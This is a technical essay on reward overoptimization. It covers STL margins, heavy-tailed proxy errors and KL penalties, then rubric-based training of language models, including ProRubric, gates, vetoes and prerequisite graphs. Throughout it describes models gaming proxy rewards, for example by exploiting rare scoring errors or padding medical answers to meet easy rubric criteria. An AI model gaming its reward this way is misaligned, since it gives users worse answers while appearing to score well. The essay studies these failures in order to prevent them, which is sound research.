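Margin and probability conflict only when chance is involved. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that if the environment is deterministic, the set of actions is finite and almost every starting state allows a run with a positive score, then any policy that maximizes the expected return satisfies the specification with probability 1. Such a policy can pick the best run from each starting state, and a run with a positive score succeeds. When chance is involved, they call the bound loose for the reason the car park illustrates.

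### Training on both objectives

Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained agents to maximize either the probability of satisfying a formula or the expected margin. Q-learning estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. The agents moved on small grids, where each move went as intended with probability 0.93. One task was to reach a corner region within 7 time units, and the other was to repeatedly visit two neighboring regions, each at least once in every 2 time units.

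| Task | Objective | Runs that satisfied the formula | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | Probability | 99.9% | 0.523 |
| Reach the corner | Margin | 100% | 1.497 |
| Repeated visits | Probability | 73.2% | 0.084 |
| Repeated visits | Margin | 93.6% | 0.422 |

In the second task, the agent trained on margins succeeded more often than the one trained to maximize the probability of success, but this doesn't contradict the car-park example. No policy can satisfy a formula more often than the one that truly maximizes the probability, so the learner that succeeded 73.2% of the time had not found that policy. Aksaray and colleagues attribute this to the lack of partial credit, which leaves the learner searching more or less at random until it happens to succeed. Both learners had 2000 practice runs, but the step size of their updates shrank by 5% with each run, so they did most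 of their learning in the first hundred.

Margin inflation was also impossible in the second task. Each region was a single grid cell, and the agent was treated as being at the center of its cell, so every successful run had a margin of exactly 0.5. The reward at each step was -e^(-50ρ), where ρ is the margin over the latest stretch of the run. This reward is about -70 billion at a margin of -0.5, -1 at a margin of 0, and practically 0 at 0.5. It is in effect a capped score, steep for failures and flat for successes. The experiment is therefore good evidence for grading failures, but it doesn't show a benefit from grading successes.

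In the corner task the reward did favor depth, and the agent went to the cell furthest inside the region. This did no harm because going deeper added no risk. A test of margin inflation would need a task like the car park, where the largest margins lie on a riskier route.

### How measurement errors pass through the score

A surplus may also not be real, because the optimizer maximizes measured margins rather than true ones. Suppose every elementary reading is within e of the truth. If the readings were all too high or all too low by e, their minimum would be off by e in the same direction. Raising a reading never lowers the minimum, so any other pattern of errors gives a result between these extremes. The same holds for a maximum, and "not" changes only the sign of an error. Applying these rules from the innermost parts of the formula outwards shows that the whole STL margin is within e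 of its true value, however many parts the formula has. By contrast, a plain sum of n readings could be wrong by n times e.

Now compare the behavior b with the highest measured margin and the behavior o with the highest true margin:

true margin of b ≥ measured margin of b - e

≥ measured margin of o - e

≥ true margin of o - 2e

The middle step holds because the optimizer chose b for its measured margin. With e = 0.1 m, a route with a true margin of 0.50 m might be measured at 0.41 m, and one with a true margin of 0.33 m at 0.42 m. The optimizer then picks the worse route and loses 0.17 m of true margin, which is within the limit of 0.2 m.

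A margin greater than e absorbs any measurement error, so clearance beyond e protects only against other disturbances, such as a pedestrian who changes direction. A designer who can estimate those disturbances can add an allowance for them to e and cap the reward for clearance at that total.

### When the error has no useful bound

The guarantee holds only if e bounds the error on every run the optimizer can reach. An engineer usually estimates e from a much smaller set, for example by checking the detector on a thousand ordinary deliveries and finding no error above 0.2 m. If a hedge on one unusual route hides people from the camera, the detector may report a clearance of 20 m when the true clearance is 1 m. The largest error is then 19 m, so the chosen route is guaranteed only to be within 38 m of the best.

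A weak search may never try the route past the hedge, in which case the engineer's 0.2 m remains accurate enough. A more thorough search tries more routes, and the largest error among them can only stay the same or grow. The 2e limit therefore fails under thorough search, when a designer would most want to rely on it.

Exact search is common in planning. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* uses a solver to find the plan with the highest margin for a team of robots, where the margin counts robots in a region beyond the number required. If a task needs one robot with an infrared sensor, a plan that sends two has a larger margin, as long as the team can also spare robots for its other tasks. The second robot may be useful if the first breaks down, but the objective doesn't limit how many extra robots count toward the margin.

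*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) formalizes the gap between tested and reachable behavior. It adopts an earlier definition in which a proxy is acceptable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy visits. The definition doesn't limit how far the two may differ elsewhere, so the worst true reward that the paper calculates for a given correlation can be arbitrarily bad in any situation the reference policy never visits.

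### Overoptimization curves in language models

Language-model developers met this problem with reward models, networks trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for large amounts of human feedback. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label the data for training a proxy reward model, then tracked the gold score while optimizing the proxy.

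The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept improving, an effect called overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

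Developers often try to limit overoptimization by penalizing drift from the original model. They measure drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new distribution P and an original Q is the sum of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x. Training then maximizes

average reward - β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The online summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that simple formulas fit the curves well, but also warns against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used much more of it than drawing several answers and keeping the best one, for the same amount of optimization. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

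### Light and heavy error tails

Whether such a penalty can work depends on how common extreme errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(-ax) for every a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

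They prove that if the original policy's reward is heavy-tailed, some other policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a very high reward t and raise the chance of exceeding it to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average, because an event with probability c/t pays at least t. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for c = 10, when the original chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ (heavy) or e^(-t) (light):

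| Reward t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With heavy-tailed error, the penalty almost vanishes but the gain in average reward remains. The new policy behaves like the original in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 and gets its extra reward from the one remaining case, where the error is enormous. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average stays close to the original policy's despite the higher reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With light-tailed error, the same gain always requires about 10 units of divergence, so a penalty can discourage it.

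The opposite happens when the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit. The best policy's true utility then grows without limit as the designer weakens the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for an optimizer that accepts any output scoring above a rising threshold, so the distinction is not specific to KL divergence.

The theorem proves that the bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training, in which case true utility may improve too. They are less optimistic about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed value. Once the average reward is large, a policy can raise it with the least divergence by making its rare errors more extreme and letting its ordinary answers get worse.

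They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 answers written by a chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. The results for random text were ambiguous for the larger model. A search for inputs with unusually high rewards found none that would let a policy gain much reward without a large increase in KL divergence. Using the best input found in 1% of answers would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised average reward by less than 0.03. These models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the result may not hold for newer reward models.

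If errors are light-tailed, the theory seems to predict no overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suggest the independence assumption fails. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but has normally distributed errors with mean zero for answers in the middle. The proxy is then unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But if the errors are large enough, the highest scores come from middling answers with lucky errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average utility of the selected answers levels off at the top of the middle range instead of growing without limit. Light-tailed errors are therefore not enough to prevent overoptimization, and a designer also has to ask which kinds of behavior the score measures badly.

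### A penalty that notices rare extremes

Liu and colleagues use a different measure of drift, the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. It grows much more than the KL divergence when a rare event becomes common. In the heavy-tailed example above, its square root is about 316 for t = 1000 and 10,000 for t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The rise in average reward can't exceed the reward's original standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A small divergence therefore guarantees a small gain if the variance is finite, which it isn't for very heavy tails.

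Their method chooses the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with a correlation r. With the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, this is equivalent to maximizing

r × A - √(1 - r²) × √(D - A²)

where A is the new policy's average proxy reward and D is the chi-squared divergence. A weaker correlation increases the relative weight of the penalty. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalizes the same divergence but trusts a single proxy. That is unsurprising, since the method optimizes the worst case directly. Its higher average reward and lower variance over a wide range of correlations are more informative.

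The guarantee applies only to policies that avoid situations that the reference policy never enters. For it to cover the delivery robot, the hedge would have to be on a route that the reference policy sometimes takes. The guarantee also depends on good estimates of how often each policy visits each situation, which Liu and colleagues identify as essential for robustness.

### Bounded truth values and unbounded margins

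Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Their paper is about language models, so applying the result to logical specifications is an inference. The error in a fuzzy truth value can't exceed 1, so it can't have a heavy tail, but a faulty sensor can produce a very large STL margin.

If the inference is right, the two kinds of score should also fail in different ways. To raise an average truth value from 0.5 to 0.9 using only false readings of 1, an optimizer needs them in 80% of runs if the other runs stay at 0.5, and a spot check would soon reveal them. With margins, a false reading of 10,000 in one run in a thousand raises the average by 10, and an inspector who watches a few dozen runs will probably miss it.

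Physical limits complicate the comparison. A distance sensor with a range of 50 m can't output 10,000 m, so its errors are strictly bounded too. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about reward models, which have only finitely many possible inputs. They treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and has the shape of a heavy-tailed distribution below them. Whether the tail matters for a margin depends on how much larger a false reading can be than an accurate one.

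A bounded score can still be inaccurate. If the score is completely wrong for even one reachable behavior, the error e is 1, the full range of a truth value, and the 2e guarantee becomes meaningless. Bounding the score prevents rare errors from dominating the average, but an optimizer can still choose a behavior that the score always gets wrong.

### What a cap leaves unsolved

Capping the rewarded margin reduces what an optimizer can gain from a false reading. With a cap of 1, the route past the hedge scores 1 despite its false reading of 18, so it ties with an accurately measured route that reaches the cap. If the best accurately measured route has a margin of only 0.4, the hedge route still scores higher. Even a tie carries some risk, because a minor term such as travel time will then decide between the routes.

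For some goals, more is always better, and capping the reward introduces a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its designer clips the profit from each trade, the agent has no reason to pay attention to very large gains or losses, which matter most. The value of a safety distance, by contrast, levels off as the distance grows, so a cap brings the score closer to what the operator wants.

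Their analysis also shows why a designer should not cap the average. Once a bounded function of the average reward is near its maximum, the optimizer gains more by reducing the KL penalty than by increasing the reward. With heavy-tailed errors, it can return almost completely to the original policy and keep the average high through a few extreme errors. All near-optimal policies then have roughly the same true utility as the original policy.

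### A smooth alternative to the cap

A hard cap gives no gradient above its limit, and it treats all successful runs as equal. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a transformation that levels off gradually:

u = ln σ(r - r_ref)

Here r is the reward, r_ref is the reward of a response that counts as good enough, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When r is far below r_ref, u rises almost in proportion to r, but once r is far above r_ref, u approaches 0 and hardly changes.

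The reward models in their study express preferences as log-odds, so σ(r - r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β = 1, training on the raw reward increases the relative probability of the better answer tenfold, although few people would notice the difference between the two. Training on the transformed reward increases it by 1%.

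They tested the transformed reward on a small language model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judged the results with two larger models not used in the training reward. The transformed reward gave better win rates than the raw reward at every level of KL divergence. It also made the model less likely to format helpful answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged. One judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

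The choice of reference was essential. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards for the original model's answers to each prompt. The same curve with a reference of 0 for every prompt performed worse than the raw reward. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off while the answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect.

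For physical margins, the steepness of the curve matters as well. The table applies the different scores to the two routes, with the reference at a margin of 1 m:

| Score | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 1 | 4.3 | Policy 2 |
| Margin capped at 1 m | 1 | 0.7 | Policy 1 |
| Log-sigmoid, margins in metres | -0.69 | -0.32 | Policy 2 |
| Log-sigmoid, margins in feet | -0.69 | -0.98 | Policy 1 |

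When clearance is measured in metres, the curve is still rising noticeably at the reference, so the extra clearance outweighs the collisions. Switching to feet makes every difference about 3.3 times larger, which makes the curve bend more sharply and reverses the ranking. Log-odds have a natural scale, so this problem doesn't arise for the reward models that Wang and colleagues studied. A roboticist who borrows the transformation has to choose a scale as well as a reference.

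Adding transformed rewards also gives a version of "and" that matches product logic, because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats its reference 90% of the time on each of two properties with one that does so 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Raw rewards rate the two equally, but the transformed sum favors the balanced answer, whose product is about 1.8 times as high. A high probability on one property can still compensate for a low one on the other. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.99 have a product of 0.297, slightly higher than the 0.292 for an answer with 0.54 on both.

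### Thresholds as constraints

A designer can also require the margin to reach a threshold, instead of rewarding it, and optimize for something else, such as low energy use. Margin above the threshold then adds nothing to the objective. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats minimum standards for language models this way. It subtracts a threshold from each constrained reward, which gives the same expression as the STL margin for "reward at least b".

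Training usually enforces a constraint through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while it complies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that this method guarantees feasibility only on average, and that averaging a large model's parameters can't produce a policy with that guarantee. It instead uses a penalty with a fixed weight, proportional to max(J, 0), where J is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit, so the penalty is zero while the policy stays within the limit.

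Both methods constrain an expected value, so they have the same problem as the car park. A policy that has a margin of 5 in 30% of runs and collides in the other 70% has a mean margin of 0.1, which satisfies the constraint "mean margin at least 0". A designer who wants few failures has to constrain the share of failed runs or an average of capped margins.

The threshold should also allow for errors in the score, like the smoothing error that misled Damera and colleagues' effort-minimizing optimizer. If the score can be wrong by up to e, the designer should require a margin above e instead of 0.

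Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, study rewards that combine several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of an answer. Each model is a useful guide only up to a certain score, which they found depends on how the models correlate. They therefore use constraints to keep every score below its limit. The constraints' Lagrange multipliers act as weights that change during training, so a model that has reached its limit stops dominating the total. They report better evaluation results.

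The main difficulty is finding the limits, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the method has to consult the true objective to do so. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) rebuilt the method for comparison and located the limit by training without a KL penalty and plotting the results against a gold model. It also replaced the original rule for keeping the multipliers between -1 and 1, because the multipliers reacted too slowly and stayed high long after training had met the constraints. Moskovitz and colleagues offer a search that finds the limits during a single training run, which avoids repeated training but still needs an evaluation score to guide it.

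### When to stop

Early stopping leaves the score unchanged and limits how far the optimizer can raise it. If the gold score peaks after 3000 training steps, the designer uses the policy saved at that step. Early stopping needs no cap, reference or constraint, and it works for errors the designer can't describe if the evaluation detects them.

The weakness of early stopping is that it ends training on every part of the specification at once. If answers become too long after 2000 steps but their accuracy is still improving at 5000, any single stopping point leaves them too long, less accurate than they could be, or both. Separate caps or limits can hold length steady while training on accuracy continues, but developers must find a value for each.

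Stopping early also does not change which behavior scores best. If training learns the pavement route first and finds the car park only later, stopping in between avoids the collisions, but a faster optimizer or a longer run will find the car park. With a cap of 1 m, the pavement route scores better however long the search continues.

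## Adding up checklist scores for language models

An answer either meets a rubric criterion or doesn't, so an optimizer can't keep raising its score on one criterion the way it can by increasing a safety distance. But it can still raise the total by meeting many easy criteria, and an answer that meets enough of them can outscore one that gets the most important point right.

### How rubric training works

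During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is its weighted rubric score. Faults such as recommending a dangerous drug have negative weights, so the program divides the total by the sum of the positive weights only and raises negative results to 0. Training then makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt:

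advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers to a prompt receive rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the last has an advantage of about 1.4 and the first has an advantage of about -1.4, so training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. If all the answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The weighted sum in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) became the standard version of the method. The paper has a language model write the criteria and label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The instructions define an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response", but a weighted sum can't express that rule. If one essential criterion has a weight of 5 and eight optional ones have a weight of 1 each, an answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.38, while one that meets only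 the optional ones scores 0.62.

### Why training favors cheap criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of compensation in rubric training, gives the example of a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident who asks what the cause could be. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing concrete urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has already said, has a weight of 8.

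If the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, the expected reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. Raising any pᵢ by 0.1 therefore increases the expected reward by an amount that depends only on that criterion's weight, however hard the improvement was. A language model can easily repeat the user's situation, but a small one may lack the clinical reasoning needed to know which symptoms call for an ambulance.

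Easy criteria also tend to improve faster. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model meets each criterion with probability pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(-θᵢ)), where θᵢ is a single adjustable number. The slope of pᵢ is then pᵢ(1 - pᵢ), which is 0.25 for a criterion that the model meets half the time and about 0.02 for one that it meets 2% of the time. With equal weights, the push on the first is about 13 times as strong.

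This explains why the model adds material that meets easy criteria, but not why its answers would get worse, since meeting an easy criterion doesn't stop it from meeting a hard one. How much worse they get depends on what the rubric leaves out. If no criterion penalizes burying an urgent referral under pages of general advice, the extra pages raise the score even though they make the referral easier to miss.

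### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medical prompts for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers to each. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each case, like those in the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria that were never used in training. These criteria test whether the answer reflects the right decision for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

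Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. A language model assigned these scores, but a judge from another model family ranked the training methods in nearly the same order.

The researchers repeated the 4B training and saved the model every 50 steps. Appropriateness on a sample of 300 prompts fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and ended at 23.8, so training would have had to stop within the first few dozen steps to prevent most of the loss.

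The average answer also grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. One criterion is that an emergency referral must not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

To test whether the addition was at fault, the researchers built ProRubric, which sorts a checklist into two to five groups called dimensions. A dimension earns its weight only if all its criteria hold. The car-accident rubric became four dimensions:

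| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizing a possible emergency | 59 |
| Explaining the possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Communicating clearly | 20 |

A language model groups the checklist items once, before training, and rewrites each group as a short description of one dimension. Each description includes a failure clause, a condition that makes an answer fail that dimension regardless of what else it contains. For example, an answer might fail for presenting the situation as non-urgent. The judge then gives one verdict per dimension.

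If the criteria hold independently, each dimension works like "and" in product logic, so the slope for one criterion is small when the others are unlikely to hold. In a dimension of five criteria, the slope is a sixteenth of the dimension's share of the total weight if the other four each hold half the time, and about 81% of that share if they each hold 95% of the time. Meeting the last missing criterion therefore raises the score much more than meeting an easy one in isolation.

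ProRubric still adds up the dimensions, so meeting one can make up for failing another. An answer to the car-accident question that fails to recognize the emergency but meets the other three dimensions scores 0.75, while one that recognizes the emergency and nothing else scores 0.25. Explaining the causes counts twice as much as recognizing the emergency, because each dimension's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

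### Measuring the incentive before training

A designer can look for these incentives without training anything. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | -0.3 | +2.2 |
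| Name only the topic | -0.4 | +0.6 | -3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | -1.4 | -5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | -0.9 | -0.8 | -2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless rewording. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops this advice and names one extra item gains about 6 points.

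Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them removed the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric also took points off for the unnecessary test. But even ProRubric deducted only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice. One possible reason is that if an answer already fails a dimension, it has no credit left to lose there.

### Which changes prevented the decline

The researchers then trained the 4B model with different versions of the reward. All the trained models in the table are averages over three seeds:

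| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
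| ProRubric with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost. Holistic scoring, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10, recovered 10.7. These two results are the best evidence that adding up the scores is itself harmful, because the criteria are identical in all three runs.

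Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and barely helped. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the run doesn't show what would happen with short answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, since ProRubric's longer answers scored almost 10 points higher. Rubric training also doesn't always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model of the same size on instruction-following rubrics with about seven criteria each. Its answers shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

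Changing the weights, the most obvious repair, failed. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, ignored duplicates and formatting, and penalized unnecessary tests. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the list, so their share of the positive weight would have risen to about 38% if all the weights had started equal. Appropriateness ended at 25.3, slightly lower than with the original sum.

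With the weighted sum, a KL penalty raised appropriateness substantially only when it was strong enough to almost stop learning. At a strength of 0.04, appropriateness was 49.3, but the model kept only a third of its gain in coverage. ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01 had higher coverage, 30.5, at almost the same appropriateness, so ProRubric and the penalty may work best together. At a strength of 0.04, ProRubric led the weighted sum by 4.3 points, less than the 5-point minimum the researchers had set in advance.

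They also added one criterion to the original checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The weighted sum then reached 34.2, almost as high as grouping. This is consistent with *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which attributes a similar decline to failures that rubrics don't cover. With the same addition, ProRubric rose to 43.1, so better criteria and better aggregation seem to help separately.

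Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, produced the highest appropriateness score. For each prompt, the training data contained the best of six answers according to the rubric. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and about the same as ProRubric on coverage. Choosing the best of six answers is light optimization of rubric scores, and it apparently didn't cause the collapse. But imitation also exposes the model to answers it might not have written itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimization strength. Fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, by 12.0 points, while ProRubric raised it by 7.1.

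### What grouping does not fix

ProRubric with graded credit, in which the judge marks each dimension from 0 to 3, did about as well as the strict version. The results therefore support the conclusion that judging criteria together is better than scoring each one separately and adding the scores, but they don't show that a group needs an all-or-nothing rule.

When the whole checklist was a single all-or-nothing dimension, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of eight, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. This would happen if, for example, each answer had a 5% chance of passing, because all eight would then fail 66% of the time. That run had lower coverage than ordinary ProRubric, but its appropriateness was as high.

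No variant fully regained the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, and adding material still raised its reward. In 35 medical cases, the researchers appended relevant material that no criterion called for. The weighted sum rose by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8.

The effect of training also varied by subject. The next table uses a different measure of appropriateness, based on four general criteria such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. The first two columns show how this measure changed during training, and the last two show how editing the untrained model's answers changed the weighted sum.

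| Subject | Trained on weighted sum | Trained on ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | -28.9 | -15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | -11.2 | -3.7 | -0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | -7.1 | -0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Writing improved under the plain sum, although unrequested material raised its reward almost as much as in medicine. The edit test can therefore detect an incentive but not predict how much harm it will do. The researchers do not explain why writing improved. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the rewording mattered there as well.

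Sometimes the user wants breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers the scholarly literature, the 4B model trained on the weighted sum scored 62.9 and the one trained on ProRubric scored 61.1. The ProRubric model's answers sometimes left out specialized methods that the other model's longer answers listed.

### Gates and vetoes

A designer who knows which criteria matter most can also let them switch the reward off. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use such a gate for models that answer questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional and compute the weighted sum, but replace it with 0 if

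- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

Optional criteria can then raise the score of an acceptable answer, but not the score of one that fails an essential criterion. In the example with one essential and eight optional criteria, the score of the answer that misses the essential one drops from 0.62 to 0.

The gate can be stricter than it looks because Yu and colleagues first rescale each criterion within the group of answers, which magnifies small differences that would otherwise hardly affect the ranking. If every answer scores well on a criterion, the scale runs from 0.5 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose the group's scores range from 0.91 to 0.99 on each of two essential criteria, and one answer scores 0.95 on both. Both scores become 0.75, which counts as partly met, so the answer gets a reward of 0 despite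 being near-perfect on both criteria.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three collections of questions. Its average scores across 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training that checked only the final answer. The method also introduced detailed rubrics, a specially trained judge and automatic checks of extracted values, so we can infer little from these gains about the effect of the gate alone.

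A veto works like a gate but targets known tricks. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria that forbid particular forms of reward hacking and multiplies the ordinary reward by their verdicts, each 0 or 1, so violating any of them makes the whole reward 0. But a veto can't stop a trick that nobody has described, and judge errors do more harm. If an answer faces five vetoes and the judge wrongly reports a violation of each 5% of the time, independently, about 23% of acceptable answers lose their entire reward.

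Outside evidence on vetoes is limited. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares several models with Rubicon-Preview, an earlier model whose developers used a large bank of rubrics and a veto-style reward. Rubicon-Preview improved on its base model in several tests of open-ended writing and conversation, but did worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. The models also differed in data and training settings, so the comparison can't show what the veto contributed.

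### Prerequisite graphs

Some criteria matter only if another one holds. An answer shouldn't earn full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only to answers that give medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, link such criteria in a graph before training. If the judge gives a criterion the score p and its prerequisite holds with probability q, the criterion counts as

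p × (q + (1 - q)λ)

where λ is the share of credit that remains when the prerequisite fails. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. With several prerequisites, they multiply p by one such factor for each.

Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence and 0.1 for factual accuracy, and the two criteria are strongly linked. The evidence score then counts as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. If factual accuracy scored 0.9, the evidence score would count as about 0.83. A weighted sum would use 0.9 for evidence in both cases.

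They compared this soft reduction with the weighted sum and with hard gates, which remove all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails. The table gives the average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft reduction | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gates did worse than the plain sum, probably because the judge is unreliable and one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes valid credit from everything that depends on it. When human annotators confirmed that the prerequisite held, hard gates preserved only 23% of the credit, while the soft version preserved 65%. This seems to conflict with ProRubric, whose strict groups beat the weighted sum. One difference is that ProRubric's judge gives a single verdict on each group, while hard gates combine separate verdicts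 and so accumulate their errors.

The score also depends on which criteria the graph links. On the medical benchmark, the correct graph scored 62.9, but rearranging its links at random lowered the score to 55.8, below the weighted sum's 56.7. Lv and colleagues also tried keeping the weighted sum and writing the prerequisites into the text of each criterion. Averaged over both models and all three benchmarks, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, about half the gain from the soft graph, which scored 73.3.

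These scores come from the benchmarks' own criteria, so they are closer to measuring coverage than appropriateness on held-out criteria. In blind comparisons, annotators preferred the soft graph's answers 72.9% of the time, excluding ties. This is stronger evidence, although the annotators judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

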